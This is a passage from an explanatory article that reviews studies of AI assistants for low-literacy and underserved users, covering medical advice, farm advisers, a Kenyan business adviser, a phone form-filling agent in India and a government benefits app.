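The same article describes a trial in *Nature Medicine* by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, with 1,298 participants in the UK. Each participant read one of ten medical cases that doctors wrote, such as a young man with a sudden, severe headache after a night out, then had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The comparison group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

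Without a human user, GPT-4o identified at least one relevant condition in the medical cases 94.7% of the time, Llama 3 99.2% and Command R+ 90.8%. People using those models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The comparison group did better than these users at identifying conditions and about as well at choosing care.

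Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16, the user's first message left out part of the case. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, but the models often didn't. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. That is about 0.75 correct suggestions per conversation, so at least a quarter of conversations must have contained none. In others, the correct condition came up, but the user didn't choose it.

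Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people sent a model very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. One British user got part of an American emergency number and then the Australian one.

The models did well when given the full case, so they can't have failed mainly for lack of medical knowledge. They were bad at getting the relevant details from users who didn't know which ones mattered. Preference training could contribute to this if raters prefer an immediate answer to a question, but the trial didn't compare models before and after that training. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions.

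The result also may not hold for low-literacy users. The British participants were acting out a written case, so they must have been able to read it. Someone describing her own illness by voice can feel what is wrong, so she might leave out more or less than they did. Her alternatives also differ. An assistant that does worse than a web search in Britain could still help a woman whose other choice is to ask a neighbour.

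When Bean and colleagues replaced the human users in their trial with AI-simulated patients, accuracy was 57% to 60%, far higher than with real people. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would expect the assistant to work much better than it does with real people.

Evidence from women closer to Kamla's situation is less conclusive. *Kya family planning after marriage hoti hai?* (Deva, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) studied a reproductive-health chatbot that the Myna Mahila Foundation, an Indian charity, built with GPT-4. Women from an underserved migrant community in Mumbai tested it, producing 2,118 questions and answers. In early trials they preferred to chat in romanised Hindi mixed with English. This is better evidence of demand for mixed language than the earlier Microsoft experiment, which required all participants to be proficient in English.

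But the women were better prepared than ordinary newcomers. Myna had paid them to write questions, taught them to record the questions in a spreadsheet, and held sessions on subjects such as pregnancy and infertility, so they could evidently read and write to some extent. Deva and colleagues examined how well the chatbot handled culturally sensitive questions and had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether women who used it made better decisions about their health.

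### Farm advice: happy users, unknown harvests

The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), funded by the Gates Foundation and run by the German development agency GIZ, produced five AI farm advisers in Kenya and Bihar, India, including Digital Green's Farmer.Chat. Such tools are needed because India has fewer than one government farm adviser for every 750 farmers and Kenya has fewer than one for every 1,000.

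*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined call from a bean farmer in Kenya who asks in Swahili when to plant. The system transcribes her question, translates it into English, fetches a weather forecast and searches a library of farming guides. A language model writes an answer from what the search returns. The system then translates the answer into Swahili and reads it to her, five to eight seconds after she asked.

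Real calls could take much longer. One project cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just under ten seconds, which implies that its users had been waiting about four minutes on average. It did this partly by using computers in the same country and sending smaller audio files.

Translation also caused errors. When a Hindi speaker said "mushroom", one system changed it to the Hindi word for mosquitoes, searched for that and returned an irrelevant answer. Translation software also confused *dhaan* (paddy) with the word for money. The projects handled English, Hindi and Swahili fairly well but struggled to add Bhojpuri, which many of Kamla's neighbours speak, or Gikuyu in Kenya.

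60 Decibels, a research company, surveyed more than 800 of the farmers, 38% of them women. It asked how likely they were to recommend the service, from 0 to 10, and calculated a net promoter score:

Score = % answering 9 or 10 − % answering 0 to 6

The score is the percentage of farmers who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. These services averaged 60, while the company's usual scores for digital farm services are 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya. Politeness could inflate all of these scores, so the differences between them are more informative than the 60 itself. Women gave higher scores than men. In interviews, farmers often said they had passed the advice on to others.

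Even satisfied farmers couldn't always understand or use the advice. About a third of the farmers surveyed said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. Since 30% of respondents had a university, polytechnic or similar qualification, the share who had trouble understanding would probably be higher among ordinary smallholders. Half of those who hadn't acted on the advice said they lacked money or couldn't get the supplies, problems that more accurate advice wouldn't solve.

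The survey had no randomly chosen comparison group and didn't measure harvests. Collis and colleagues, who include the project's funder and managers, say partners are preparing studies of yields and incomes. Those studies should also compare the assistants with simpler services. Earlier research found that Digital Green's farming videos, which don't need a language model, got farmers to adopt new methods, and that text messages had a modest effect at low cost.

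### A business adviser in Kenya

A trial in Kenya measured how an AI assistant affected small businesses' sales and profits. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of businesses ranging from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. Half got a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, and the other half got a standard business guide. The researchers surveyed the owners four times over two months, and 97% answered every survey.

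The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses were doing better than the median before the trial with those whose businesses were doing worse. The table shows the adviser's effect on an index of sales and profits, in standard deviations.

| Owners | Effect | 95% range | Approximate change in sales or profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | None detected |
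| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% lower |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | About 15% higher |

The loss for weaker businesses is more certain than the gain for stronger ones. The range for the stronger half includes zero, so its gain could be due to chance, although the gap between the two halves is unlikely to be. The adviser cost a few dollars per owner, compared with hundreds for most business training, so a real gain of 15% would be very good value.

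According to earlier research, people seldom read guides like the one the comparison group got, so the weaker owners probably did worse with the adviser than they would have with no help. A company that looked only at the average would have concluded that the adviser was harmless.

In 2024, Otis and colleagues thought weaker business owners in the trial did worse because they asked about harder problems. The published version of their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead finds that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice but acted on different parts of it.

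*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' later account for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, says weaker owners were more likely to follow generic tips, such as cutting prices or buying advertisements. These raised costs or reduced margins without bringing in enough customers. Stronger owners found ideas that suited their business. A car wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and an internet café owner rented out gaming equipment.

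This explanation is plausible but less certain than the effects themselves, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which tips people followed. Weaker owners may have cut prices because they couldn't afford to try anything else. The account describes the same trial, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The weaker owners were not low-literacy users. The median participant was 26 and had a college degree, and everyone had to read the adviser's messages. The trial still suggests a problem for someone like Kamla. Its designers told GPT-4 to answer each question with three to five pieces of advice. The owner then had to choose among them, much as the British participants had to choose among possible illnesses. An assistant could instead ask about the user's circumstances and recommend one thing. This might not work better, since one bad recommendation could do more harm than a mixed list,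 but a trial could easily compare the two designs.

### Filling in a form by phone

Some tasks, such as filling in forms, require less judgement from the user. Many Indian benefits require a form, and more than half of the women in the country's poorest fifth can't read at all. Health workers usually fill in the forms for them, one woman at a time. Dalmia and colleagues built FormBharo ("fill the form" in Hindi) to fill in forms over the phone. ARMMAN, an Indian health charity, is piloting it in rural Maharashtra to enrol low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers in a programme of care during pregnancy and after birth.

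Suppose a pregnant woman calls. The agent asks her name and waits until it detects that she has stopped speaking. Speech recognition turns her answer into text, and a language model picks out any information the form needs. If she has also given her district, the agent won't ask for it later. The same model writes a brief acknowledgement, which the agent speaks so that she isn't left in silence.

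Fixed rules then check each answer. A phone number must have ten digits, for instance, and a child's date of birth must be in the past. If an answer fails, the agent asks again, up to a set number of times. If it passes, the rules save it and select the next question. They select the question about how many months pregnant the woman is only if she has said she is pregnant. A second language model puts the chosen question into natural Hindi, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. If the caller interrupts, the agent stops and listens.

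The language models interpret what the user says and phrase the replies, while the rules determine what counts as a valid answer, what to ask next and when to give up. If a model ran the whole call, it might skip a question or accept a nine-digit phone number, perhaps only occasionally, which would make the fault hard to find. The rules work the same way every time, and ARMMAN's staff can read them.

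The rules also repair some of the models' mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash made an error in about 4% of turns even with perfect transcripts. Every error was a number in the wrong data format, which the rules converted, and the finished forms were 100% correct. The main results don't include a version in which a model controls the call, so they can't show how much the rules help overall.

Dalmia and colleagues tested the system with five invented mothers. Five Hindi-speaking women recorded scripted answers in good conditions, with background noise, at a different distance from the microphone, and speaking faster or slower. The team combined the 380 recordings into 960 simulated calls. The table shows the percentage of form fields that ended up correct, first with a perfect transcript and then with one from Scribe v2, the team's chosen speech recogniser.

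| Model that picked out the answers | Perfect transcript | Speech recogniser's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 98.90% | 93.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.66% | 93.01% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.00% | 92.50% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.35% | 90.10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.95% | 89.37% |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.56% | 58.66% |

GPT-5.5 was nearly perfect on clean text but did slightly worse than the smaller, cheaper GPT-5.4-mini on recorded speech. GLM-5.1 did very badly with one speech recogniser but got 90.92% of fields right with another. A charity therefore can't choose the best recogniser and the best language model separately and assume they will work well together. The team picked Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was almost as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but faster and less than half the price. They ruled out Gemini Pro as too slow.

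An accuracy of 92.5% per field still leaves many forms with a mistake. If a call fills ten fields and errors are independent, all ten are correct only

0.925^10 = 46%

of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult calls, so the share of perfect forms would be somewhat higher. The rules would reject a phone number with a missing digit, but they can't tell that one of the ten digits is wrong. Reading important answers back to the caller could catch some of these errors. Dalmia and colleagues acknowledge that wrong data could delay or deny care, and say that wider use needs ways to confirm and correct answers.

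The rules can also exclude a caller. After several failed attempts to get a valid answer, the agent skips some fields, such as her name, but ends the call if it still needs her district or her child's date of birth. A health worker would probably find another way to ask. Transferring the call to a person would prevent a speech recognition problem from blocking her enrolment.

None of these numbers comes from real enrolments. The speakers gave complete answers, while real callers hesitate, correct themselves and answer a different question. But the recordings were fixed, so the test couldn't show how many errors callers would correct when the agent asked again. The test also had no human comparison. Health workers make mistakes too, and FormBharo would be useful if its error rate were similar to theirs and it enrolled more women than they can reach.

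### First-time users and a government app

People need to find out which benefit to apply for before they can fill in an application form. *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access* (R, Voora and colleagues, 2025) compares two tools for this, tested by 15 low-paid cleaners, guards and hostel staff at a university in southern India. The tools were myScheme, a government app with menus and a form, and Prabodhini, the researchers' prototype, which accepts spoken questions and answers them with GPT-4o. Both use the same government information.

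The participants had basic experience with smartphones. The paper's text gives their schooling as Class 5 to Class 12, but its participant list includes three women with no formal education and a man with a diploma. After a short tutorial, each person tried both apps on the same phone, in varied order.

Only two people completed the myScheme form without help. The form asked whether they were officially below the poverty line, which most didn't know or found confusing, and whether they worked in the "organised" or "unorganised" sector. Some participants suggested replacing "urban" and "rural" with "city" and "village". Nobody used the search box, which is designed for people who already know the name of a scheme. Even those who finished the form often got suggestions that were irrelevant or didn't apply in their state.

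With Prabodhini, people could describe their situation instead. One man named his village and said he wanted to open a stationery shop, and the app listed schemes with their eligibility rules. Participants preferred Prabodhini. They didn't know which app the researchers had made, so they were less likely to be favoring it out of politeness than users who know whose product they are judging.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of conversation, though. The government app worked only in English and Hindi, and 12 of the 15 participants spoke Telugu, which Prabodhini supported. A Telugu form with everyday words might have removed much of the difference. The researchers also helped people who got stuck with either app, so the study doesn't show how often people would succeed at home without that help.

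Older research on phone services suggests that how well a service handles speech matters more than whether it uses speech at all. Dalmia and colleagues cite a 2010 field study by Patel and colleagues, of a voice forum for small farmers in rural India, as evidence that people preferred pressing keys to poor speech recognition. In 2009, Sherwani and colleagues found that both low-literate and literate people completed more tasks with a carefully designed speech system than with an equivalent one that used keys.

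Digital Green found that typing or even recording a question put off many first-time users in rural areas, who found it easier to tap on pictures and videos. This was part of the reason Digital Green moved from the messaging service Telegram to its own Android app. But people with basic phones can't use an app, and the AIEP projects found phone lines indispensable for reaching many women and older people. It is still hard to serve people who need pictures to get started but have only a basic phone.

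First-time users may also stop early. R and colleagues cite earlier findings that people with little digital experience often accept the first satisfactory result or give up if they don't find one. In their own study, all 15 participants finished the first task, which was to find a relevant scheme, but only two went on to check whether they were eligible or learn how to apply. The others said the language in myScheme was too difficult, or they were confident they could use Prabodhini later.
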